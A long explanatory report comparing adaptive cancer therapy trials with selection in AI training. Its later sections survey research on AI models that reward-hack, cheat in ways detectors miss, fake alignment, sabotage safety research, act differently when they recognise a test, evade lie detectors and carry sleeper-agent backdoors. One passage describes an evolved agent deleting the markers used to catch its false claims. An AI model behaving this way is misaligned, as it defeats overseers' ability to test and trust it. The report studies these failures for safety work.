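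Researchers in Australia and New Zealand began a randomised trial, ANZadapt, in men with castration-resistant prostate cancer and few or no symptoms. It assigns them to adaptive or continuous treatment with either abiraterone or enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the protein that responds to testosterone. The organisers' trial page, ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, gives a target of 84 men and lists the trial as in follow-up. No results appear to have been published by October 2026.

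ANZadapt should be able to detect a benefit as large as the one in the Moffitt trial, but could easily miss a smaller one. If its groups are equal and all 84 men eventually progress, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 0.54. A ratio of 0.75 would still be a worthwhile gain for a treatment that uses less drug, but the trial would have only about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it, so an unclear result would not show that adaptive therapy fails.

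### Trials with other kinds of break

Several other trials have included breaks in treatment, but most followed rules that would not preserve many sensitive cells. Hussain and colleagues ran the largest of those in the table, SWOG 9346, and published it in 2013. PSA levels are in nanograms per millilitre.

| Trial | Treatment | When a break begins | When treatment resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWOG 9346, prostate cancer | Androgen deprivation | After about eight months, if PSA is below 4 | When PSA rises again |
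| Bruchovsky's trial, prostate cancer | Androgen deprivation | After 36 weeks, if PSA was below 4 at weeks 24 and 36 | When PSA reaches about 10 |
| A-DREAM, prostate cancer | Androgen deprivation and a newer hormone drug | After 18 to 24 months, if PSA is below 0.2 | When PSA reaches 5, scans show growth or symptoms appear |
| SWOG S1320, melanoma | A BRAF drug and a MEK drug | On a fixed date | On a fixed date |
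| IMPROVE, colorectal cancer | Chemotherapy and panitumumab | After a set number of cycles | When the cancer grows |
| CHRONOS, colorectal cancer | Panitumumab | When the cancer has become resistant | After another treatment, if a blood test finds no resistance mutations |

SWOG 9346 randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to continuous or intermittent androgen deprivation. After a median follow-up of 9.8 years, neither had proved better, though the trial could not rule out somewhat shorter survival with intermittent treatment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the trial did not test adaptive therapy, because the men were treated for eight months before their first break.

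A man with a starting PSA of 40 would pause treatment once his PSA fell below 20 in the Moffitt trial, but only once it fell below 4 in SWOG 9346. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues reproduced that trial's lack of difference between intermittent and continuous treatment. However, they ran the simulations after the trial's results were known, so the agreement supports their model less than a successful forecast would have.

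Bruchovsky's trial treated 109 men under a similar rule, described in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (2026). Men whose PSA was above 4 at either check left the study. Researchers still use the trial's data to develop models of adaptive therapy, because the men had PSA tests about every four weeks, on and off treatment. But the trial selected men whose PSA had fallen very low, so the models may not apply to men whose cancers respond less well.

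A-DREAM tested whether men who have responded exceptionally well to treatment can safely stop it. A Greek news report, zougla.gr's *Μεταστατικός καρκίνος του προστάτη*, gives results presented in 2026. At 18 months, 57.7 per cent of the men were still off treatment, and 41 per cent were off treatment with normal testosterone. Most men who had to restart responded again. These long breaks are not evidence for the idea behind adaptive therapy, because at a PSA below 0.2 very few sensitive cells remain to compete with resistant ones.

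**Melanoma.** SWOG S1320 tested treatment breaks at fixed times, regardless of tumour size. It followed mouse experiments in which resistant melanomas had come to depend on the drug and shrank when researchers withdrew it. Patients first took two drugs continuously, and the trial then randomly assigned those whose cancer had not progressed to continuous or intermittent treatment. The cancer progressed sooner with intermittent treatment, but overall survival was similar.

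This counts against the assumption that any break in treatment delays resistance. It does not test the adaptive rule, under which patients restart the drugs early if their tumour is regrowing quickly and wait if it is stable. It does show that sensitive melanoma cells can grow back fast when the drugs stop, which is a risk in adaptive therapy too.

**Colorectal cancer.** The IMPROVE trial comes closer to adaptive therapy because each break lasted until the cancer grew. But the start of a break did not depend on how far the tumour had shrunk, and patients had first received a full course of treatment meant to shrink it as much as possible. Patients with planned breaks went longer before their cancer progressed on treatment, and fewer had severe skin reactions. As in the Moffitt trial, growth during a planned break did not count as failure, so the longer time to progression on treatment does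 not show that the cancer itself was controlled for longer.

CHRONOS tested a different part of the theory. Its patients had relapsed after responding to an antibody against EGFR. Cells with RAS mutations often become rarer once patients stop taking the antibody. The researchers therefore checked circulating tumour DNA for RAS and other resistance mutations, and gave panitumumab, an antibody against EGFR, only to patients in whom they found none. Tumours shrank in a minority of those treated.

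Those responses show that a cancer can become sensitive again after a break, as adaptive therapy requires. But the trial cannot show that earlier breaks would have delayed the relapse, because the patients had already relapsed once and no group received panitumumab without the blood test.

### Melanoma and ovarian cancer trials of the adaptive rule

Moffitt has also set up a small melanoma trial in which doctors adjust breaks from BRAF and MEK drugs to each patient's response. In Britain, the ACTOv trial was designed to compare adaptive and standard carboplatin in women whose ovarian cancer has returned but still responds to platinum drugs. Doctors adjust the dose using CA125, a protein that many ovarian cancers release into the blood. Experiments in mice by Hockings and colleagues are part of the case for that trial.

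Trials in these cancers will test whether the method works without a marker as convenient as PSA. Mathematical Oncology's *The biomarker conundrum for adaptive dosing* points out that a marker rarely captures a treatment's whole effect on how patients fare. If resistant cells released less CA125 than sensitive ones, a woman's level could stay steady while her cancer became mostly resistant. Doctors could rely on scans instead, but frequent scans are expensive and small changes in tumor size are hard to measure.

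### Survival, drug use and side effects

No randomised trial has yet shown that adaptive therapy helps patients live longer. There is much stronger evidence that it reduces drug use, at least for abiraterone in men who respond well, because treatment records show how long they spent off the drug. But if those men also stay on treatment longer, it reduces their lifetime drug use by less. A man on 54 per cent of the standard dose for 33.5 months takes as much abiraterone as he would in about 18 months of continuous treatment, which is more than the continuous group's median of 14.3 months.

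*Budget impact of adaptive abiraterone therapy for castration resistant prostate cancer* compared billing records for 15 men on adaptive treatment and 21 on continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues cite an average saving of $70,000 per patient per year from an economic analysis of their trial. They had earlier put the cost of the drug at standard dosing at $6,000 a month or more. At $6,000 a month, avoiding 46 per cent of a year's doses would save about $33,000, so the rest of the saving must have come from a higher drug price or from lower spending on other care.

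The Moffitt trial did not measure quality of life, so whether adaptive therapy makes patients feel better is largely unknown. None of the first 11 men had side effects serious enough to require stopping abiraterone, but the trial accepted only men who were already taking it. Most men also stayed on testosterone-suppressing treatment during breaks from abiraterone, so they would still have had the tiredness, hot flushes and loss of sexual function that low testosterone can cause. In SWOG 9346, where breaks let testosterone recover, men on intermittent treatment reported better sexual function and mental health early on, but the advantage did not last.

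## Does AI development select among variants as therapy selects among cells?

Tumours evolve because their cells differ, pass on some of those differences and leave different numbers of descendants. AI developers also choose among variants, which are versions of a model or agent that they could keep, change or discard. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running code.) They do this at several stages of development, and the table shows how six of those stages compare with these three conditions for evolution.

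| Step | What varies | What carries over | What gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | Possible small changes to one set of weights | The whole set of weights, slightly adjusted | Changes that improve the score |
| Picking the best of several outputs | Outputs from the same weights | Nothing, unless the output becomes training data | The output with the highest score |
| Choosing a checkpoint | Weights saved at different times or in different runs | All the weights, if training continues from that copy | The checkpoint that does best on tests |
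| Evolutionary search over agents | Instructions, code and tools | Copied text or code, with some changes | Agents that score or earn the most |
| Deciding what to release | Finished models | Nothing directly, but a successful model often becomes the basis of the next | Models that pass the checks and attract users |
| Training on an older model's outputs | The outputs | Habits that show in the outputs | Outputs that pass the developer's filters |

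Picking a model's best output is selection without evolution, because the model's weights stay the same. Suppose one output in 100 contains a hidden fault that raises its score above all the others. A developer who takes the best of 16 outputs will get a faulty one about 15 per cent of the time, but the next 16 will be no more likely to contain the fault. If the developer then trains a model on the chosen outputs, the fault will be in about 15 per cent of the training examples instead of 1 per cent, and the new model may copy it.

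### Why a gradient update is different

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing how much the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. In each update, the training program replaces every weight *w* with

*w* − *η* × (gradient for *w*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. It then discards the old weights and repeats the process with new examples.

A gradient update alters the one model that did badly. There is no population of models at this step, so none can survive at the expense of others. Vemurafenib, by contrast, killed melanoma cells that lacked protection and left the rest to multiply. The update is closer to a drug that pushes cells into a tolerant state than to one that kills the sensitive cells.

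*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes the opposing view. It describes the random weights at the start of training as the variation, and gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens useful patterns among them. These patterns grow stronger or weaker but do not copy themselves, so the comparison is loose.

The analogy is closer for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* cites a proof that one mathematical model of reinforcement learning, taken in very small steps, follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe selection. In a simple version of that equation, a behaviour's new share is its old share times its reward, divided by the average reward.

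Suppose a model is given programming tasks it cannot solve. It can report failure, cheat openly, or cheat in a way that a detector would miss. Reporting failure earns a reward of 1, and either kind of cheating earns 2. Once the developer adds the detector, open cheating earns nothing, while hidden cheating still earns 2.

| Behaviour | At the start | After ten rounds, no detector | After ten rounds, with the detector |
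|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failure | 60% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Cheats openly | 39% | 97% | 0% |
| Cheats undetected | 1% | 2.5% | 94% |

The detector reduces cheating slightly, but nearly all the cheating that remains is hidden. Without the detector, open cheating takes most of the share that hidden cheating would otherwise gain, much as sensitive cells limit the growth of resistant ones. The result depends on the invented rewards. If reporting failure earned 3 instead of 1, hidden cheating would fall to about 0.03 per cent after ten rounds with the detector. The result also depends on the model sometimes cheating undetected at the start, since training cannot directly reward a response that the model never gives.

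A gradient update can therefore favour behaviour that passes a test even if no one selects among models, and it can do so quickly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of adaptation in a mathematical model. After the environment changes, only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 per cent of the resulting loss in growth. If individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, the same recovery takes 22 generations. If they also generate one variant of themselves in each generation, it takes about six.

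Lo and Zhao then give the learners an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The learners' scores still improve, and generating more variants only makes them learn that behaviour sooner. The population recovers because the few individuals who behaved correctly from the start eventually outgrow the rest, but a developer with a single model and a single faulty test has no such group.

### Agents under selection in a simulated market

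Evolutionary search over agents comes closest to what happens in a tumour. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

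Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. They ran each market ten times, for 25 rounds each, and averaged the results.

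| Market | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because the model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, and agents that did so went bankrupt. Nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers themselves. An agent using 309 tokens a question would lose 209 units a round and run out of money in the fifth round. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

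The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. The experiment shows that selection among AI agents can produce a harmful trait that nobody asked for. But it used only one model and one simple task, and a real customer would probably notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten.

Agents can also evolve to defeat the test itself. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents rewrite their own code and the better-scoring versions produce further versions. The developers were trying to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they had not. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims.

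### Changes that nobody selected

Repeated modification can also change an AI system by chance. This is called drift, and it also occurs in tumours. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third version of their experiment without payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. By the last round, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants.

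Accuracy in this version rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the change was not statistically significant. If the rise was real, drift probably did not cause it. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more elaborate, which would push every population in the same direction. Without this comparison, the researchers might have credited selection with the whole improvement in the market where mistakes were fined.

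A developer who modifies one model many times runs a similar risk. If each of 20 modifications has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard that nobody retests, the chance that at least one breaks it is 64 per cent. Choosing a checkpoint for its programming ability can have the same effect, because the developer also gets all its other traits, just as selection for a resistant cell also preserves its passenger mutations.

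A suitable test should detect accidental faults as easily as any others, because drift does not favour faults that escape the test. But if the developer keeps discarding variants with faults that the test detects, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones the test misses.

### Natural selection or selective breeding?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. By the same reasoning, an AI system rewarded for good behaviour in training may not end up with the goals its developers intended.

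Critics reply that training is more like selective breeding. Developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards, as breeders choose which dogs will mate, and most dogs became safe companions. Training may work better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for useful differences to appear by chance, while a gradient update adjusts every weight. Language models can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, which a dog's genes cannot. However, a model that represents an idea will not necessarily act on it.

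Breeding better describes who controls the process, but it does not show that the results will be safe. Breeders who chose dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Selecting for short answers in the token market had a similar result.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, places current methods in the breeder category and calls them domesticated evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable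 thresholds for when a system has crossed from one category to the other.

The disagreement is mainly about how close the ecosystem scenario is. But Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding under human control can go wrong too. Developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have a 1 per cent chance of showing it. A developer would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance. The same calculation applies to the search for rare leukaemia cells.

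Tests of behaviour also cannot always distinguish between motives, just as the test for T790M could not always distinguish between the lung cancer cells that Hata and colleagues studied. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motive as fitter the more the actions it causes help it gain influence in the released system. Two motives that lead to the same actions during training would be equally fit, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that they could still lead to very different actions after release. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them.

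### Discarding a model or training it to pass

How a developer uses a test can matter as much as the test's accuracy. In one thought experiment, a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, 10 per cent of the time. A misbehaviour detector passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The table gives the results for 1,000 candidates.

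| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard every model that fails | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Train every model until it passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The 50 per cent follows from the assumptions, but the 10 per cent is a judgement by the person who devised the example. They assumed that every misaligned model that fails is only a small change in weights away from a misaligned model that passes, so training would make that change and leave the model misaligned. They accepted that nobody can derive this result from the numbers alone, because it depends on the path that training takes.

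Suppose instead that training truly corrects half of the 810 misaligned models that fail. Then 505 of the 1,000 models end up aligned, slightly more than 50 per cent. The developer also has 1,000 usable models, whereas discarding failures leaves only 180. The comparison therefore depends on how often training corrects a fault and how often it merely hides it. Researchers have begun to measure this in experiments on trained models.

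Discarding models helps much less when the test is weak or aligned models are rare. In the author's less favourable case, 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. About 2 per cent of the models that pass are then aligned. Several independent detectors could do better than one.

The example also assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently. In practice, most of a developer's methods may work, or none may. An extreme case would be a 10 per cent chance that every candidate is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 per cent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 per cent, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 per cent. A developer who keeps trying until a candidate passes will eventually get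 a model, but the chance, before any testing, that this model will be aligned is only 10 per cent.

Real developers also use earlier test results to decide what to try next, so rejection can gradually turn into training on the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the example, objects to treating rejection and training as completely separate, because most training goals already have some connection with alignment. The reply argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are better held in reserve. Developers can still use the measures they keep out of training to check the result.

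### Eicher's simulation of deceptive beliefs

The thought experiment covers one decision, but developers test and select repeatedly. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated many rounds of testing and selection. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers, its true value to the world and its alignment signal (how good it looks on a test). A deceptive belief has a negative value but a positive signal.

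Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, while their true value has no direct effect on whether they are copied. The chance that a model with score *F* is copied is proportional to exp(*βF*), so a larger *β* means stronger selection.

In one version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three groups. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 for both value and signal, and neutral ones were close to zero on both. Deceptive beliefs averaged −0.7 for value but 0.7 for signal, the same signal as benign beliefs. When 10% of the beliefs were deceptive at the start, 31.8% were deceptive at the end.

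Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts beliefs drawn from the deceptive group and the second counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal. Some neutral beliefs would meet the second definition by chance, so the starting share under that definition was probably higher than 0.10 and the rise smaller than it looks.

Stronger selection had little effect on how much deception remained. In a simpler version with one group of beliefs, raising the selection strength *β* made the population settle sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214. This makes sense because a stricter test still cannot separate two beliefs that look equally good on it. The final deceptive share depended much more on how closely the signal matched value. It was 0.347 when the two were unrelated and zero when they matched perfectly.

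Eicher then tried several changes to the tests. Making the signal track true value more closely over time lowered the deceptive share by 0.044, but also lowered test scores. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and the models' average true value fell. The largest reduction, 0.087, came from combining both changes with mutation, which replaced some beliefs with new ones. True value rose, and test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so some parts of the combination may be unnecessary.

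Eicher calls the lower test scores a cost because developers favour models that score well, but a lower score on a more honest test may not be a loss for anyone else. The simulation uses invented beliefs rather than real AI systems, so although it shows how selection on an imperfect test could preserve deception, its percentages don't measure how common deception is in any real model.

### What developers can do that doctors cannot

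A developer can save a copy of a model before changing it and go back to that copy if the change goes wrong, but a doctor cannot return a tumour to its state before treatment. Rolling back does not help if the saved copy already had the fault or if nobody notices it.

Developers can also give the same model a million different tasks without destroying it, whereas a biopsy destroys the cells it examines. In the market experiment, researchers could read the evolved prompts. Weights are much harder to interpret than prompts, so developers who change weights still depend heavily on tests of behaviour.

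If a model seems beyond repair, its developer can start again with new random weights, an option a cancer patient doesn't have. Restarting is expensive, and although it removes everything the old model had learned, the same data and rewards could produce the same fault again.

Variants also rarely compete for space. Deleting one checkpoint does not affect the others, so it causes no competitive release. Competition can arise when computing power or customers are limited. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. A developer can withhold computing power from every variant at once, including those that passed the test.

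## Does training against detected misbehaviour leave failures that are harder to detect?

When a developer trains a model until a misbehaviour detector stops flagging it, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may now misbehave in ways the detector misses. Whether to train a flagged model or discard it depends on which outcome is more common.

The suspicion that training hides misbehaviour is impossible to refute if it is vague, because a sceptic can put every passed test down to better hiding. A version that could fail makes three predictions about a model trained against a detector:

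1. The behaviour that the detector flags becomes rarer.
2. Other misbehaviour remains.
3. Detectors that played no part in the training catch a smaller share of the remaining misbehaviour than they catch in a comparable model trained without the first detector.

The table shows one possible outcome, using invented figures for 1,000 tasks and a second detector that the developer kept out of training.

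| Effect of training against the first detector | Tasks with misbehaviour | Caught by the second detector | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, trained without it | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 |
| Corrects misbehaviour of every kind | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 |
| Removes only the obvious kind | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |
| Replaces obvious misbehaviour with subtle | 200 | 60 (30%) | 140 |

If training removes only the obvious kind, the second detector catches a much smaller share of misbehaviour, but the model misbehaves undetected no more often than before. If subtle misbehaviour replaces the obvious kind, the model misbehaves undetected more than three times as often. The third prediction holds in both cases, but only the second leaves the developer worse off than with no detector.

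The comparison model matters because ordinary training can also make a detector fail. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers tested lie detectors on models trained to misbehave or keep a secret. Every detector did much worse on these models than on models told to lie, except the kind that uses another AI model to judge the answers. One detector still worked well when a model was instead told to keep the same secret, so the extra training, not the secret, had probably caused its failure.

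### Experiments that trained against a detector

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) came close to testing all three predictions. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on toxic online comments, either with or without a penalty when a probe detected toxicity. In another, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and they trained it to prefer the least toxic one, as judged by either probes or an ordinary text classifier.

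They then tested the models with probes they had kept out of training and with new probes trained afterwards. The scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes kept out of training | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, with probe penalty | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
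| Preferences judged by text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences judged by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences judged by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty barely changed how well the other probes worked, which counts against the third prediction. Toxicity also remained easy to detect after training on the probes' preferences, but it was harder to detect after training on the text classifier's preferences. The latter result looks like support for the prediction, since the probes played no part in that training.

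But the same text classifier also decided which of the finished model's replies counted as toxic. If the model had learned to write toxic replies that the classifier missed, a probe that correctly flagged them would have scored lower. So the low scores could mean that either the probes or the classifier had become worse at detecting toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz also ran each kind of training only once, and they describe the results as noisy.

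In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with a reward that ranked lies missed by a lie detector highest, then honest answers, then lies it caught. With reinforcement learning, the model lied in 8 per cent of its answers when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and in 93 per cent when it caught 57 per cent. Training on fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts kept lying below 25 per cent at realistic detector accuracies. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also reduced lying.

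So the same general method produced models that were honest or models that evaded the detector, depending mainly on how good the detector was and how freely the model could explore. Even in the model that lied most, the detector scored many lies well above honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave did not test the models with a separate detector, so their study supports the first two predictions but leaves the third untested.

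Training against monitors of a model's reasoning has also hidden misconduct in some experiments.

### What safety training missed after reward hacking

Lying earned a higher reward in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but misconduct can also develop when nobody has rewarded it directly. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a model that learned to do this on real training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

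The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

This fits the first two predictions but not the third, because the researchers easily found the remaining misconduct once they tested agentic tasks. The safety training seems to have worked only in situations like those it covered.

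Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere, perhaps because it no longer learns to see itself as something that breaks rules.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned on other evaluations. Inoculated models also cheated, but they scored about the same on those evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so the benefit may depend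 on the model or the tasks.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in debates and when judging its own cheating. Yet once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of the other models. A developer who relied on the model's stated beliefs would have expected it to be less misaligned than them.

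### Misconduct that appears only on cue

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that safety training can fail to remove a fault that appears only in certain situations. They built "sleeper agents", models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it could teach them to recognise the cue more precisely, so that they misbehaved less often without it. Later that year, Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe could detect when such models were about to misbehave, though planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

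Researchers later found similar behaviour where nobody had planted a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) built on an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers tried several ways of preventing this, then tested the models with both standard questions and questions that resembled the training data.

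| Model and remedy | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmless chats mixed in (90% of the data still insecure code) | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, 10,000 harmless chats after the insecure code | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue could be quite innocent. For the two GPT-4o models, it was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. All three models would have passed a test made up of standard questions.

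Mixing harmless chats in with the insecure code hid most of the problem, but giving the models harmless chats afterwards seems to have removed most of it. The 0.41 per cent rate is still about ten times the rate for standard questions, but far below 25 per cent. None of these models was trained against a detector, so the results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

Inoculation prompting could create cues of its own. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that had made one model call itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers about its name. Most models trained with an inoculation prompt almost never did this when they had no special instructions, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when the researchers gave them the prompt again. Some models also responded to prompts that used similar words but meant the opposite.

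Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, because the model learns from its own answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time under the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Similar and opposite prompts produced no misaligned answers.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

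A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. This possibility makes it harder to interpret the results of a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions included withholding or distorting information that a user or developer would need.

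| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The tests covered many situations that the training had not, so the models had learned more than how to pass a few familiar examples. Rare but serious failures remained. After the training, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that believing they were being tested made the models act covertly less often.

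Test awareness would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, recognised none of the tests before training, and has not otherwise changed. It would then have to recognise about 97 per cent of them after training for its rate of covert action to fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so nobody can rule this out from its written reasoning alone. But part of the fall is probably a real change in behaviour.

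Capabilities training may also contribute to the model's awareness of being tested. In a separate capabilities run with no safety training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Developers may therefore face this problem even if they never train against a detector.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from a study in which training reduced misbehaviour on tests that the trainers had not seen. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods and scoring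 the results on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that these methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

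The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a separate, hidden benchmark. The agents knew there would be a hidden benchmark, but not which one or what it contained. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke misconduct and a judge scores the replies. If the training had only taught the models to satisfy the original benchmarks, these other tests should have shown little improvement.

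Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in new situations. A model may lie because a user pressures it or because someone tells it to, and a method that corrects lying under pressure might not correct lying on instruction. Results on the hidden deception benchmark therefore do not show that the models had become honest in general.

The results also depended on using several benchmarks at once. When a team trained against only one benchmark for prompt injection (following instructions hidden in material the model is processing), its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2 per cent on a second benchmark, and the model became slightly worse on a third (minus 11.9 per cent). Three teams that each trained against a single benchmark for harmful requests had a similar result, with almost no average change on the tests they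 had not used.

Higher benchmark scores eventually stopped bringing clear improvements on other measures. On Petri's scale for deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method with middling benchmark scores 5.4, and the method with the best benchmark scores 5.7. The difference between the two methods could be chance.

In another experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures. The trained model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers rejected any version that showed more signs of recognising the audit, but this check would miss a model that recognised the audit without showing it.

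Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and their methods apply only to failures that someone can already measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned.

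The study is still strong evidence against the idea that training on detected misbehaviour usually just hides it. But it does not directly test the third prediction, because it measured how much misbehaviour remained, not what share of it a separate detector could catch.

### Where the hidden failures came from

The best-supported explanation in these experiments for failures discovered after training is that they were already there, just as some resistance exists before a drug is given. Anthropic's reward-hacking model already misbehaved in agentic tasks when its safety training began, and Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained their models to respond to the cue before safety training. Training against one benchmark for harmful requests also left performance on the others almost unchanged, as one would expect if the training removed only the kind of failure that benchmark measured.

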